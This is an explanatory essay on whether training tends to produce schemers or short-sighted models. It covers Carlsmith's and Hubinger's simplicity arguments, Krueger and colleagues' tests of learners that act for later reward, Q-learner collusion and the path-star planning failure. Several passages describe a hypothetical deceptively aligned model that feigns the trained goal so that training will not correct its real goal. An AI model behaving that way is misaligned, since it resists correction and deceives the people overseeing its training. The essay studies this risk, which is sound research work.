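Carlsmith roughly estimates how much computation a schemer uses to decide to seek reward. Suppose a network has 1,000 layers and can carry out at most 10,000 steps in sequence for each input, and this decision takes ten of them. The schemer then uses about 0.1 per cent of its computation before it starts on the task. He compares this with the earlier upper estimate for the reduction in parameters from a simpler goal, which was a millionth, or 0.0001 per cent. The share of computation used is a thousand times larger than the share of parameters saved, and Carlsmith's best guess is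 that the extra reasoning outweighs the benefit of the simpler goal.

The comparison depends on how much a given share of computation matters relative to the same share of parameters, and nobody has measured that. Carlsmith calls the calculation initial and hazy. A model might do the extra reasoning alongside its other work, or store the conclusion instead of repeating the reasoning, though storing it could take up parameters. Extra reasoning may also make a model less simple, because the network needs circuits to carry it out. If those circuits fix parameters that could otherwise vary freely, schemers occupy a smaller share of parameter space.

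Carlsmith also compares two people who stack bricks for a million years, one out of love for the work and the other for a large payment at the end. He would bet on the one who loves the work, because that person would pick up many small tastes and habits that help with stacking. A model that cares directly about its task might have a similar advantage over one that does the task for a distant goal, though Carlsmith puts little weight on this.

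Hubinger expects larger models to favour simple algorithms more than smaller models do, because they have more computation available to run an algorithm that is short but slow. Designers could weaken this tendency by giving models less time or computing power, but this may also make the models less capable.

Carlsmith thinks other differences between training runs, such as how much space a model has for written reasoning or how early its designers stop training, could easily hide both effects. The collector with no time limit may need even less extra reasoning. If it doesn't know that it is in training, it isn't deciding to seek reward for strategic reasons, so it wastes only whatever effort it spends on stamps that don't count tonight.

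### When a longer horizon earns more reward

Hubinger's separate argument for long horizons concerns a model that has learned the wrong goal. Suppose training rewards stamps of every colour, but the collector wants only blue ones. It passes up good offers on red stamps and earns less reward than it could. Now suppose it understands how training works, and its horizon grows until it cares about blue stamps indefinitely. It may then collect stamps of every colour during training, so that training doesn't change its goal, and go after blue ones later. The longer horizon therefore raises its reward.

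This argument depends on a difference in reward between the two goals, not on simplicity, so it would work even if the longer horizon took more bits to describe. Unlike the time-limit argument, it also assumes that the model has a mistaken goal and understands its training. *How likely is deceptive alignment?* notes that a model that already has exactly the right goal gains nothing by becoming deceptive. Simplicity matters only for explaining why training wouldn't correct the goal instead. The right goal might be so complicated that extending the horizon takes a smaller change than correcting the goal.

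Wheaton, in *Deceptive Alignment is <1% Likely by Default*, objects that gradient descent follows small improvements, and that a slightly longer horizon wouldn't be one. Suppose 300 days of training remain. If the blue-stamp collector starts looking two days ahead instead of one, it still has no reason to hide its preference, because it would give up blue stamps on both days and get nothing in return. Pretending benefits it only if its horizon extends well past day 300. Until the horizon is that long, Wheaton expects lengthening it to lower the reward, because the model would be weighing later results against present ones.

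Carlsmith has a similar doubt. He imagines a man who mostly wants to spend the near future with his family. It seems unlikely that a tiny change to the man's brain could make him care chiefly about the distant future, and it might take changes to much more than one separate "goal". But Carlsmith doesn't rule out this route for AI models, because intuitions about what small steps can achieve are unreliable. For example, people have found it hard to believe that eyes could evolve. There may also be a more gradual path. If a model already has a long-term drive that has begun to produce high-reward behaviour, gradient descent could strengthen it a little at a time, and each step would raise the reward.

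### Programs that imitate a person

A 2022 analysis on the AI Alignment Forum finds that the myopic solution is usually simpler when the task is to imitate a person. It compares myopic imitators with deceptively aligned models that give the same answers in training.

The analysis treats a trained model as a computer program. Training on general data gives the program a detailed model of the world, made up of reusable functions. Further training then adds a short algorithm that calls these functions, and a built-in interpreter runs it. The algorithm must fit the further training data perfectly and stay within a generous limit on running time. Among algorithms that meet these conditions, only length affects probability, and each extra bit roughly halves it. The post's author is confident that current deep-learning systems don't satisfy these assumptions, and offers the analysis mainly as a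 method.

Calling a function or concept costs

−log₂(number of uses of the concept ÷ total uses of all concepts)

bits, where the uses are those within the model's own program. Concepts that come up often get short names, as common letters do in Morse code. If the program uses one concept half as often as another, calling it costs one more bit. A more efficient program could save further bits by taking context into account, since some concepts tend to follow others.

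In the analysis, if an algorithm gets a training example wrong, the program also has to memorize the correction, and every bit of it adds to the program's complexity. The program isn't allowed to compress several corrections into a rule, because the rule would be a new algorithm and might bring back the far-sighted planning the designer wanted to avoid.

In an invented example, three programs have to reproduce a person's replies. One models the person, one predicts what the training set contains, and one has the goal of collecting stamps and gives the expected replies so that it can collect them later. The training set has 65,536 examples with 256 possible replies each. Correcting a wrong reply therefore takes 24 bits: 16 to identify the example and 8 to specify the right reply. The editors of the training set replaced one rude reply with a polite one. The program that models the person gets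 this example wrong and needs a 24-bit correction. The other two predict the polite reply, because one models the training set and the other works out what training rewards.

| Program | Concepts it calls, with their frequency | Bits if no reply was edited | Bits with one edited reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models the person | "model a reply" (1 in 1,024), "this person" (1 in 4,096) | 10 + 12 = 22 | 22 + 24 = 46 |
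| Predicts the training set | "predict an entry" (1 in 2,048), "this training set" (1 in 4,096) | 11 + 12 = 23 | 23 |
| Wants stamps | "choose what brings the most" (1 in 512), "stamps" (1 in 32,768) | 9 + 15 = 24 | 24 |

If nobody edited a reply, the program that models the person is favoured over the stamp planner by 4 to 1, but a single edited reply shifts the odds to about 4 million to 1 in favour of the planner. The result is so sensitive because the analysis requires a perfect fit. If training stopped with a few errors left, the program that models the person wouldn't have to memorize the correction.

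Myopic imitators were usually simpler across the algorithms and assumptions compared in the post. One of the two leading imitators models the person directly and seems to have good properties. Its weakness, as in the example, is that it can't exploit differences between what the person would say and what training rewards.

The other leading imitator, which predicts the training set, is also myopic, but in some cases it generalizes terribly. If the people who checked the training answers often approved confident mistakes, for example, a program that predicts the training set will keep making them after training, including on questions that the person it was meant to imitate would have answered correctly. Training would have selected a myopic solution, as the designer wanted, but the solution would do the task badly.

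The frequency rule also means that training data can change how simple an algorithm is. Suppose an algorithm combines four concepts at 15 bits each, or 60 bits in total. If people write about it often enough for a model to learn it as a single concept, the model can refer to it by name. Even if the algorithm were only one of the trillion best-known things, its name would take about 40 bits. Saving 20 bits would make the algorithm about a million times more probable under this prior. The post's author worried that describing deceptive algorithms online could make them more likely to appear in future models, so they kept the detailed comparison where simple web crawlers wouldn't find it.

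Not every short-sighted goal needs a stated time limit. A short-sighted goal of collecting stamps does, but a goal of saying what a particular person would say does not. The same may be true of predicting text. Carlsmith reports that Hubinger and co-authors consider minimizing next-token prediction error about as simple as the simplest long-term goals, which is one reason they are more hopeful about models trained only to predict text.

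Language models now often go through reinforcement learning as well, where the reward depends on a result. Fu, Frans and colleagues (2026) note in *Long-Horizon Language Model Reinforcement Learning via Progressive Point Matching* that most current methods reward only the final outcome, which makes learning slow on long tasks. On very hard maths problems, this kind of reward produced no progress. The paper's method compares a model's work with one reference solution and rewards partial progress on each segment, which did lead to improvement. Rewarding each segment gives feedback sooner, but it doesn't put a time limit on the model's goal. Under either method, a model could learn the goal of solving the problem within the space it has for its answer, or the goal of getting it solved eventually by any means, and its success rate in training might be the same.

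## Learners trained on immediate reward that acted for later reward

In the 2019 exchange about horizons, Ofer suggested that evolutionary algorithms, which select among whole models, might favour far-sighted models even if gradient descent does not. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) tested both kinds of method on problems small enough to check by hand.

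"Auto-induced distributional shift" is a change in a learner's data that the learner causes. A news recommender scored on how well it predicts clicks, for example, can raise its score by predicting better or by making its audience easier to predict. Some of these shifts are welcome, as when a collision warning makes the driver brake and so prevents the collision it predicted. The paper is about cases where the designer wanted only better predictions. Changing the audience raises later scores, so a learner that counts only its immediate score should have no incentive to do it.

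### Present, revealed and pursued incentives

Krueger and colleagues distinguish between incentives that are present, revealed and pursued. An incentive for a behaviour is present if the behaviour would improve the learner's performance. It is revealed to a particular learner if that learner, with enough capacity and training, would learn the behaviour more often than chance; otherwise it is hidden. A learner pursues the incentive if it behaves that way.

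In the news example, there is an incentive to drive some readers away if others are easier to predict. This incentive may be hidden from a recommender that gets no information about how its choices affect the audience. It may be revealed to a second process that compares recommenders over several weeks, because those comparisons include the effects on the audience. Even then, the incentive may have no effect, because it could be too hard to work out which articles drive readers away.

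A learner may therefore behave well because an incentive is hidden from it, or because it is too weak to pursue one that has been revealed. To tell these cases apart, the researchers built two "unit tests" simple enough that any learner should pursue an incentive once it is revealed. In both, the intended solution is myopic, and a learner fails if it gives up immediate reward for later reward.

When an incentive is hidden from a learner, the behaviour it would encourage may still happen by accident. The researchers often prefer this to forbidding the behaviour, because they want a recommender that tries neither to change people's preferences nor to keep them fixed when people meet a good argument.

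### The two tests

The first test is a prediction problem with no inputs. At each step the learner predicts two random numbers that each average zero, and its loss is the squared error. The best prediction is therefore 0 for both. However, if the learner predicts more than 0.5 for one target, the other target has no variance at the next step, so the learner can predict it perfectly.

Predicting just over 0.5 adds about 0.25 to the expected loss on the first target. If the other target normally has a variance of 1, this prediction removes a loss of 1 from the next step. A learner that keeps predicting this way has a total expected loss of about 1.25 per step, compared with 2 for the intended solution.

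The second test is a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting but both do better if both cooperate. Here the agent plays against its own previous action, which it can't observe. Its rewards are:

| | Defects now | Cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
| **Defected last step** | −1/2 | −1 |
| **Cooperated last step** | 1/2 | 0 |

Whatever the agent did last time, defecting raises its current reward by 1/2 and lowers the next step's reward by 1. An agent that always cooperates earns 0 per step, and one that always defects earns −1/2. The training objective has γ = 0, and the designer wants the agent to defect.

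### What selection among whole learners did

Ordinary training passed both tests. In the prisoner's dilemma, the agent learned through REINFORCE, a method that makes an action more likely when it brings a higher reward. The agent had one adjustable number, which set its probability of defecting. Defecting always earned 1/2 more than cooperating at the current step, so the updates made defection more likely.

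The researchers then added meta-learning, in which an outer loop adjusts or selects learners while an inner loop trains them. They mainly used population-based training, which trains many learners in parallel. Every T steps, it replaces the worst-scoring fifth with copies of learners from the best-scoring fifth, then randomly changes settings such as the learning rate. The copies include the learners' parameters, so the outer loop can select behaviour directly.

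Learners trained this way often failed both tests when the population was large. The loss function and the rewards had not changed, and the inner loop was still fully myopic. Failures were more common when the intervals were short, because the outer loop then had more chances to select. Krueger and colleagues tried populations of 10, 100 and 1,000, and the larger ones failed more because they were more likely to contain an unusually cooperative learner for the outer loop to copy.

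The outer loop scored each learner only on the last step of the interval, yet this was enough to favour cooperation. If a learner defects with a steady probability p, its expected reward at any one step is

(1 − p) − (1 − p)/2 − 1/2 = −p/2

where the first term comes from its previous action and the second from its present one. The reward falls as p rises. The inner loop compares two actions after the same past and favours defecting. The outer loop compares two learners with different pasts, and it favours the one that has been cooperating.

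Population-based training produced cooperation even when the outer loop acted after every step (T = 1). In the paper's example, five learners all cooperate until one switches to defection. The defector earns 1/2 while the others earn 0, so the outer loop copies it over one of them. At the next step, the new defector earns 1/2 and the original one earns −1/2. The researchers describe this as a repeating cycle. If one continues the example using the reward table, both defectors then earn −1/2 and the outer loop starts copying cooperators over them. By the sixth step, all five cooperate again.

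The researchers ran separate experiments to test two suspected causes: a longer time span, and a correlation between a learner's present policy and its previous action. To test the first, they replaced population-based training with an outer loop that used REINFORCE to maximize total reward over the last T steps. The learners cooperated only when T was greater than 1.

Carlsmith's concept of the incentivized episode, the period over which training rewards foresight, fits this result. Adding the outer loop lengthened that period, although the reward at each step and the inner loop's discount factor stayed the same. The learners' cooperation brought more reward within the longer period, so it isn't evidence that they acquired goals beyond anything training rewarded.

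An outer loop can also be manual. An engineer who tries a hundred training setups and keeps the one with the best results over a month is selecting across episodes, though among far fewer candidates than an automatic loop.

### A Q-learner that kept returning to cooperation

The second experiment used Q-learning with no outer loop. Q-learning estimates each action's value and usually takes the action with the higher estimate. With γ = 0, each estimate was the average reward the agent had received for that action. On one step in ten, the agent chose at random between the two actions, so it took the lower-valued one about 5 per cent of the time.

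The paper shows five runs, and in three of them the agent settled into cooperating about 80–90 per cent of the time. A calculation from the reward table gives the true value of each action to an agent that mostly cooperates and to one that mostly defects:

| | Defecting is worth | Cooperating is worth |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent that mostly cooperates** | 0.95 × 0.5 − 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.45 | 0.95 × 0 − 0.05 × 1 = −0.05 |
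| **Agent that mostly defects** | 0.05 × 0.5 − 0.95 × 0.5 = −0.45 | 0.05 × 0 − 0.95 × 1 = −0.95 |

Defecting is better by 0.5 in both rows, so an agent with accurate estimates would always come to defect. In the runs that passed, the estimates ended near the second row, at about −0.45 for defecting and −0.92 for cooperating.

In the failed runs, one of the agent's two estimates was always out of date. While the agent cooperated, its occasional defections usually earned 1/2, so its estimate for defecting rose above its estimate for cooperating. The agent then started to defect, but its second defection in a row earned −1/2, so the estimate for defecting soon dropped. Because the agent rarely tried cooperating during this time, its estimate for cooperating still reflected the period when it cooperated regularly. That estimate was now higher, so the agent went back to cooperating.

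The paper reports that both estimates stayed near −0.07 in the failed runs, which is enough to work out how long each phase lasted. Defecting earns 1/2 after cooperation and −1/2 after defection, so an average of −0.07 means that 43 per cent of defections came straight after cooperation. Runs of defection therefore lasted about 2.3 steps. By the same reasoning, 7 per cent of cooperative actions followed a defection, so runs of cooperation lasted about 14 steps. These figures imply that the agent cooperated 86 per cent of the time, which agrees with the reported range.

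The failure depended on how the run began. The researchers gave the agent one artificial memory of defecting twice in a row and earning −1/2, and they set its first "previous action" to cooperation. With this start, 10 of 30 agents failed, including the three already described. Without it, the agent always learned to defect. The cooperation persisted when the researchers extended the runs from 3,000 steps to 50,000, though they had no proof that it would continue forever.

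### Two learners playing each other

Economists have studied a similar effect because they worry that pricing software might learn to keep prices high without anyone telling it to. In *Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion*, Banchio and Mantegazza (2022) analysed two Q-learners playing a prisoner's dilemma. Each player has two dollars to keep or put into a shared pool. The pool grows by a factor g, between 1 and 2, and the players split it equally. Keeping the money pays more whatever the other player does.

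In simulations, the learners mostly kept their money when g was low. When g was high, they cooperated much of the time, in irregular cycles. They had no memory of earlier play, so they can't have cooperated out of fear of retaliation. The explanation is again that the estimate for the less-used action lags behind. When one learner starts to defect, the other soon does too, and both learn that defection has become unprofitable before they learn that cooperation would now be too.

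With a simplified model in which both learners start with the same estimates, Banchio and Mantegazza show that lasting cooperation is possible only if the rate of random exploration is below

1 − √((2 − g)/g)

Below this threshold, the starting estimates determine whether the learners settle into defection or the cooperative pattern. The discount factor doesn't appear in the formula, so cooperation doesn't require the learners to value the future.

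The game against one's own past has the same balance of payoffs as this one with g = 4/3, because in both cases defecting gains half of what the other side's cooperation is worth. The threshold is then about 0.29, well above the exploration rate of 0.1 that Krueger and colleagues used. The formulas predict that the learners will cooperate on about 89 per cent of steps. The model matches the unit test only approximately, because it assumes small, steady updates, while the agent in the test averaged all its past rewards. But it still helps explain why the agent's first memory made such a difference.

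If an algorithm updates every action's estimate at the same speed, the cycles disappear. For instance, a learner could calculate after each step what the other action would have earned. In the unit test, its calculations would then show the difference of 1/2 at every step.

Other results for paired Q-learners vary with the details. In simulations reported in *Learned Collusion* (2023), joint cooperation didn't last long. The players alternated between cooperation and disorder until their estimates fell, then got stuck in a long period of defection. Dolgopolov's *Reinforcement Learning in a Prisoner's Dilemma* proves that, for a wide class of such algorithms, learning always ends in one of two states, and that the learning rate and the payoffs determine whether the players cooperate or defect.

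*Self-Play Q-learners Can Provably Collude in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2023) proves that a Q-learner playing a copy of itself can, with high probability, move from constant defection to a more stable kind of cooperation. It learns a strategy known as Pavlov, which repeats a move that went well and changes one that went badly. But the paper's example uses a discount factor of 0.6, so the learner's objective already counts later rewards. *Algorithmic Cooperation* (Kasberger, Martin and colleagues, 2026) compares how Q-learners and people cooperate and punish defection in an infinitely repeated prisoner's dilemma. In both studies, cooperation is a sign of unintended non-myopia only if the objective excludes later rewards, since cooperating in a repeated game can be sensible for a player who cares about the future.

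### Cooperation with later copies

An agent could also cooperate because it reasons about copies of itself, like the agent in *Open Problems with Myopia* that refrains from pressing the button. The Q-learner reaches a similar result without this reasoning, since it stores only two averages. In both cases, an agent that is cooperating now has probably been cooperating already.

*Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) examines what happens when the environment responds to an agent's policy as well as to its actions. The main example is Newcomb's problem, in which a predictor fills an opaque box only if it expects the agent to take that box alone, and a second, transparent box always contains a small prize. In one version, which uses probabilities instead of a firm prediction, taking both boxes always adds 5 to the expected reward. Yet an agent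 that takes only the opaque box with probability p earns 5 + 5p on average, so it earns the most by always taking only the opaque box.

Bell's team call a policy "ratifiable" if every action it takes is the best one available, given that the agent follows that policy. They prove that learners that estimate the value of actions, such as Q-learners, can settle only on ratifiable policies, provided that their estimates become accurate and they eventually take the action they estimate to be best. Cooperating in a prisoner's dilemma isn't ratifiable when the opponent follows the same policy as the agent, so a Q-learner that meets these conditions can't settle on cooperation there, even though cooperating would earn it more.

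The failed runs in the unit test don't contradict this. The agent kept switching between actions, though its long-run share of cooperation was stable. Bell and colleagues note that how often an agent takes each action may converge even when its policy doesn't. Their theorem also assumes that random exploration dies away, which didn't happen in the unit test.

The theorem explains why a learner that compares actions behaves differently from a process that compares whole policies. One commenter on *Open Problems with Myopia* expected REINFORCE-like methods to train reward-seeking agents to defect against copies of themselves, if training includes such games, but thought population-based training might produce collusion instead. A more recent paper, *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026), uses the theorem to argue for agents that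 evaluate policies more directly, and tests one on small problems like Newcomb's. Such an agent might do better when others can predict its behaviour, but if the designer wants myopia, its ability to evaluate policies could cause the failure that the unit tests are meant to detect.

Xu and Hubinger want a decision procedure that always defects against its copies. Causal decision theory, which counts only what an action causes, already does this. But they expect that an agent using it would want to modify itself, because on many problems it earns less than agents that also consider what their actions are correlated with.

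### Rotating learners through environments

Krueger and colleagues propose a remedy called "context swapping". They run N learners in N copies of the environment and move every learner to a different copy after each step. If N is larger than the number of steps between outer-loop updates, no learner returns to the same copy before the next round of selection.

In the prisoner's dilemma, a cooperating learner still gives up 1/2 now, but the rival that arrives next gets the benefit of 1. If every learner is equally likely to follow a cooperator, defectors score 1/2 more on average, so the outer loop selects them. Rotation also stops a Q-learner's own last action from determining its current reward.

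This reduced non-myopic behaviour almost to the level of ordinary training in both tests. The main exception was population-based training with only ten learners and selection after every step, where up to 20 per cent of actions were still cooperative. None of the Q-learners ended up cooperating most of the time.

### The simulated news recommender

The researchers also built a crude model of a news service, with ten types of reader and ten types of article. At each step one reader visits, a small neural network chooses an article for the top position, and the reader clicks on an article. Seeing a topic at the top makes that type of reader more interested in it. Readers who like the top article become more likely to return, while those who dislike it become less likely to.

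The network learned to predict clicks, and in half of the experiments, an outer loop selected among 20 such networks every ten steps by accuracy. Selection made the networks accurate sooner. It also made the audience and its interests change faster, and made the interests change more overall. After a few hundred steps, the audience usually had only one type of reader.

The audience would have changed even without the outer loop, because the researchers built those effects into the simulation, so the two training methods have to be compared at the same level of accuracy. Population-based training caused less change than ordinary training below about 60 per cent accuracy and more change above it. Krueger and colleagues take this to mean that only fairly strong learners can exploit the incentive. A test on a weak learner could therefore miss it. The pattern held only when the initial audience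 was roughly even across types and readers came and went faster than their interests changed.

Rotation didn't work here. Under population-based training, it had no clear effect on how quickly or how far the audience changed, and without the outer loop it mainly made learning harder. The researchers attribute this to the copies of the news service growing apart, so that the best recommendation in one is no longer the best in another, whereas the copies in the unit tests stayed nearly identical. Real audiences would presumably differ at least as much as the simulated ones, so rotation is hard to rely on outside the laboratory.

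### An experiment that would isolate simplicity

None of these results shows that training favours non-myopic solutions because they are simpler. In the unit tests, non-myopic behaviour came from selection over longer periods and from data that depended on the learner's own recent behaviour. The REINFORCE agent in the prisoner's dilemma had only one parameter, which made it defect when high and cooperate when low. Simplicity could hardly have played a part there, since neither solution had a shorter description.

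To test the argument that a goal without a time limit is simpler, an experimenter would have to remove both of these causes. The networks would learn by gradient descent alone, with no selection among them, and the environment would reset after every episode so that a network's actions could not affect its later data. The myopic and non-myopic solutions would also have to earn exactly the same reward in training.

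The experimenter could then vary how hard the time limit is to represent. Suppose networks learn to collect stamps within a day, and waiting until the afternoon sometimes brings more stamps. One group receives a signal showing how much of the day is left, while the other has to work this out by counting steps. After training, both groups choose between ten stamps today and a hundred tomorrow. If simplicity favours the goal without a time limit, more networks in the second group should wait for the hundred.

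A network might also wait because it can't detect that the day is about to end, so the experimenter would first need to check that both groups can detect this. The experimenter could also weaken the simplicity bias, as Mingard and colleagues did in small networks. If simplicity is the cause, the difference between the two groups should then shrink.

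## A simple short-sighted rule that fails at planning

Krueger and colleagues' learners acted for later reward when the designer wanted them to maximize only immediate reward. The opposite failure occurs when a task requires planning but training produces a rule that involves none. Probably the clearest example comes from the path-star task, a puzzle that Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024) designed in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction* to be easy for a person to solve and easy to analyse.

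Several arms of equal length leave a central node, and each arm ends at a different node. The model receives a list of all the connections in random order, followed by the names of the centre and the goal, which is one of the end nodes. It has to write out the path from the centre to the goal.

### Two ways to write the path

Suppose that three arms leave node 12:

- 12 → 40 → 7 → 31
- 12 → 5 → 66 → 18
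- 12 → 23 → 90 → 54

The model receives only the nine connections, in shuffled order: 66→18, 12→23, 7→31, 12→5, 40→7, 90→54, 5→66, 12→40, 23→90. If the goal is 18, the correct answer is 12, 5, 66, 18.

One solution traces the path back from the goal, 18. The only connection into 18 comes from 66, the only one into 66 comes from 5, and the only one into 5 comes from the centre. Reversing the order of these nodes gives the answer. A model could also follow every arm outwards and keep the one that ends at 18, but tracing back avoids that search.

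The other solution copies the next node from the list. If the path has reached 5, the copying rule finds the connection that begins with 5 and writes the node at its other end, 66. It then finds the connection that begins with 66 and writes 18. This works everywhere except at the centre, where three connections begin. The rule doesn't use the goal, so it can only guess among 40, 5 and 23 there.

The copying rule is short-sighted because it looks only one connection ahead, whereas a model that traces back works out the whole arm before it writes the first node. But tracing back doesn't meet the stricter test for non-myopia, because the model doesn't sacrifice accuracy on the first node to improve later ones. The model gets the first node right by finding the later ones, just as inferring a noun helps a model choose between "a" and "an". The ordinary training objective therefore favours tracing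 back, which has the lower loss on new graphs, but training often fails to find this solution.

### How the revealed answer hides the problem

Language models usually learn by teacher forcing, in which the model predicts each token of a training text from the correct earlier tokens, even if it would have written different ones. In the example, it predicts 66 after seeing 12 and 5, and 18 after seeing 12, 5 and 66. The copying rule gets both right. Bachmann and Nagarajan call it the "Clever Hans cheat", after a show horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its trainer's involuntary cues.

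Only the choice of 5 depends on the goal. If a model copies perfectly and gives each of d arms the same probability, its loss is ln d nats on the first node after the centre and zero on the rest. Its total loss per path is therefore ln d nats regardless of arm length, or about 0.69 for two arms, 1.10 for three and 2.30 for ten. With two arms and paths of 20 nodes, the average loss over the 19 nodes after the centre is only about 0.036 nats, but half of the paths the model writes lead to the wrong place.

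Bachmann and Nagarajan argue that the remaining loss gives the model too little guidance to learn to trace back, because tracing back takes several operations in a row and one wrong operation spoils the result. Suppose that a network has ten possible operations for each of five steps. Only one of the 100,000 combinations predicts the first node better than chance, so a combination with four correct steps predicts it no better than one with none.

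The later nodes could have helped, because each is the answer to a shorter version of the same problem. In the example, 66 is one step back from the goal and 5 is two steps back. A model that had learned to find 66 from the goal would need only one more step to find 5. Under teacher forcing, however, the model soon learns to predict 66 by copying. The loss on that node falls to almost zero, so it has almost no further effect on the model's parameters.

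In the formal version of this argument, the search time grows exponentially with the number of steps. Bachmann and Nagarajan list exceptions. If a network tends to repeat the same operation at every step, it has only ten sequences to try in the example above, not 100,000. Tracing back repeats a single operation, so such an inductive bias could make the problem much easier. The problem is also easy if only one node lies between the centre and the goal, because a single look-up finds that node.

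### What the models learned

Bachmann and Nagarajan tested three models. One was a small transformer, the standard design for language models, which they trained from scratch. The others were GPT-2 Large, a larger transformer already trained on general text, and Mamba, which has a recurrent design. For each graph shape, the models trained on 200,000 examples with node names drawn from 100 numbers. The test graphs had the same shape, so the models didn't have to generalize to longer paths or more arms.

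Training continued until the models fitted the training paths, for up to 500 passes through the data to see whether they would suddenly generalize, as in grokking. All three did no better than guessing on new graphs. They wrote the correct path 48.5–49.8 per cent of the time on graphs with two arms, 19.1–20.2 per cent with five, and 8.1–10.3 per cent with ten.

The models had evidently memorized the first nodes of the training paths, so their training loss could fall well below ln d. On a new graph, a model that spreads its probability evenly over the arms has a loss of ln d, and a model that guesses confidently has a higher loss.

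To check that the models were copying, the researchers gave them a randomly chosen first node and let them continue. On graphs with up to ten arms, the models followed that node's arm to its end at least 95.9 per cent of the time, even when it led away from the goal. On graphs with 20 arms, where the models had trouble fitting even the training data, the figure was zero.

Two changes to the training tested the explanation. In one, the model wrote the path in reverse, starting from the goal. Only one connection ends at each node along the way, so the model could look up every node from the one before it. In the other, called "teacherless" training, the researchers replaced the revealed answer with a row of identical dummy tokens. The model had to predict the whole path from the graph, the centre and the goal, and had no earlier nodes to copy from. GPT-2 Large gave these results:

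| Arms | Nodes in path, with the centre | Chance | Ordinary training | Reversed path | Teacherless training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 | 50% | 48.9% | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| 2 | 20 | 50% | 49.2% | 99.9% | 0% |
| 5 | 5 | 20% | 19.4% | 99.6% | 99.0% |
| 10 | 5 | 10% | 10.3% | 99.8% | 97.8% |
| 20 | 5 | 5% | 3.5% | 99.9% | 0% |

The two smaller models also learned to write the path in reverse almost perfectly on graphs with up to ten arms. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because a model working in reverse can write down each step before taking the next, whereas in the original task it has to complete every step internally before writing the first node.

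Teacherless training tests that ability directly. GPT-2 Large learned it on several graphs, which shows that copying had kept the network from finding a solution it could learn. But the method was unreliable. The small transformer succeeded only on the smallest graph, and Mamba failed on all of them. In most of the failures, the models couldn't fit even the training data. When GPT-2 Large succeeded on graphs with five arms, it learned the later nodes before the earlier ones, as one would expect if it was working backwards from the goal.

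In another test, GPT-2 Large had to predict only the first node, so there was nothing to copy. It was still only about as accurate as guessing, at 50.2 per cent on two arms and 18.9 per cent on five. Copying therefore does harm by removing the help that the later nodes could have given, not by making the first node harder to predict.

Addition shows a milder version of the effect. In sums of three-digit numbers, the leading digit of the answer can depend on a carry from the last column. A small transformer learned fastest when it wrote the answer in reverse, somewhat more slowly with teacherless training, and slowest in the ordinary format. The shortcut is harder to identify here, though the first digits of an answer do give some information about the rest.

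### Why this differs from accumulating errors

People often object that language models accumulate small errors. A model with a 1 per cent chance of error at each token has about an 87 per cent chance of making at least one error in 200 tokens. People who make this objection assume that the model has learned to predict each token well and goes wrong only because it continues from its own mistakes.

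In the path-star task, the model goes wrong when choosing the first node. When Bachmann and Nagarajan supplied the correct first node, the small transformer completed almost every path correctly, even with paths of 40 nodes. Longer paths made an error slightly more likely, but this effect was tiny compared with that of guessing at random which path to take from the centre.

The two problems need different remedies. A program that checks a model's work and lets it backtrack can often correct an occasional error. In this puzzle, such a program could also detect that a path ended at the wrong node and try another arm, but it would find the right arm by elimination. The model still couldn't predict which arm was right, and trying every first move might take too long in a task with many more of them.

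### Whether teacher forcing is to blame

Frydenlund re-examined the task in *The Mystery of the Pathological Path-Star Task for Language Models* (2024), training a six-layer transformer on two million graphs with two to five arms and paths of five nodes. Frydenlund ran each setting 11 times from different random starts and counted a run as successful if it reached 95 per cent accuracy. No run succeeded on the original task, but every run succeeded when the paths were reversed.

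Frydenlund then changed how the graph appeared in the prompt. When each arm's connections stayed together and in order, all the runs with two arms succeeded. So did four of the 11 with three arms and one of the 11 with four or five. When the goal also came before the graph, every run succeeded. An ordinary language model can use only earlier tokens when it processes a token, so a goal at the end of the prompt can't affect how the model processes the graph.

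In these versions, the model can find the goal in the list and jump back a fixed number of positions to the start of the goal's arm, so it can succeed without learning to trace connections. Its success still shows that a model can learn the first node under teacher forcing if that node is easy enough to find, even when it can get all the later nodes by copying.

Frydenlund also suspected that the training data made memorizing too easy. With two arms there are about 10¹⁸ possible combinations of graph and goal, so even a training set of two million examples almost never includes the same graph with different goals. The model can then link the answer to an irrelevant detail of the graph. To prevent this, Frydenlund added copies of each training graph with another goal.

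This wasn't enough for the ordinary language model, which never solved the fully shuffled task. But an encoder-decoder model, which can read the graph in both directions before it writes, succeeded under teacher forcing in one of 11 runs with two arms and in three of 11 runs with three arms. With two extra goals per graph, it succeeded in five of 11 runs with three arms. The best results came from a larger model that reads in both directions and learns to fill in hidden tokens. It solved the task in every run with two, three or five arms and in ten of 11 runs with four.

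Frydenlund proved that a transformer of the ordinary model's type can represent a solution, so the task was not beyond its design, though the simpler methods need more layers as the arms get longer. The paper concludes that the failure comes from combining teacher forcing with a model that reads in only one direction. The encoder-decoder succeeded only rarely, so teacher forcing may still be a serious handicap, but it doesn't make the task impossible.

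It is uncertain how far the problem extends beyond this puzzle. Bachmann and Nagarajan suggest that it could affect stories in which a writer must plan a hidden backstory before writing the conflict it explains. A model trained on such stories might learn to predict the resolution from the backstory it has already seen, and never learn to plan the backstory. They didn't test this, and they acknowledge that the failure may not extend to ordinary text. Frydenlund expects the failure in tasks where a model must rebuild a graph from shuffled connections, but doubts that it applies more generally.

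### Training a model to predict further ahead

Multi-token prediction keeps teacher forcing, but at each position the model predicts the next token through one output and the tokens after it through others. In *How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction*, Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) used the additional outputs only in training, and the trained model generated one token at a time.

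On graphs with two arms and paths of five nodes, a model that predicted just two tokens at a time reached 100 per cent accuracy with 500,000 training examples. A model trained the ordinary way stayed at 50 per cent no matter how much data the researchers used.

One extra token may be enough because it shortens the hardest part of the problem. At the centre, the model must first output a node three steps back from the goal, then one only two steps back. Once it can find the second node, it needs one more step to find the first.

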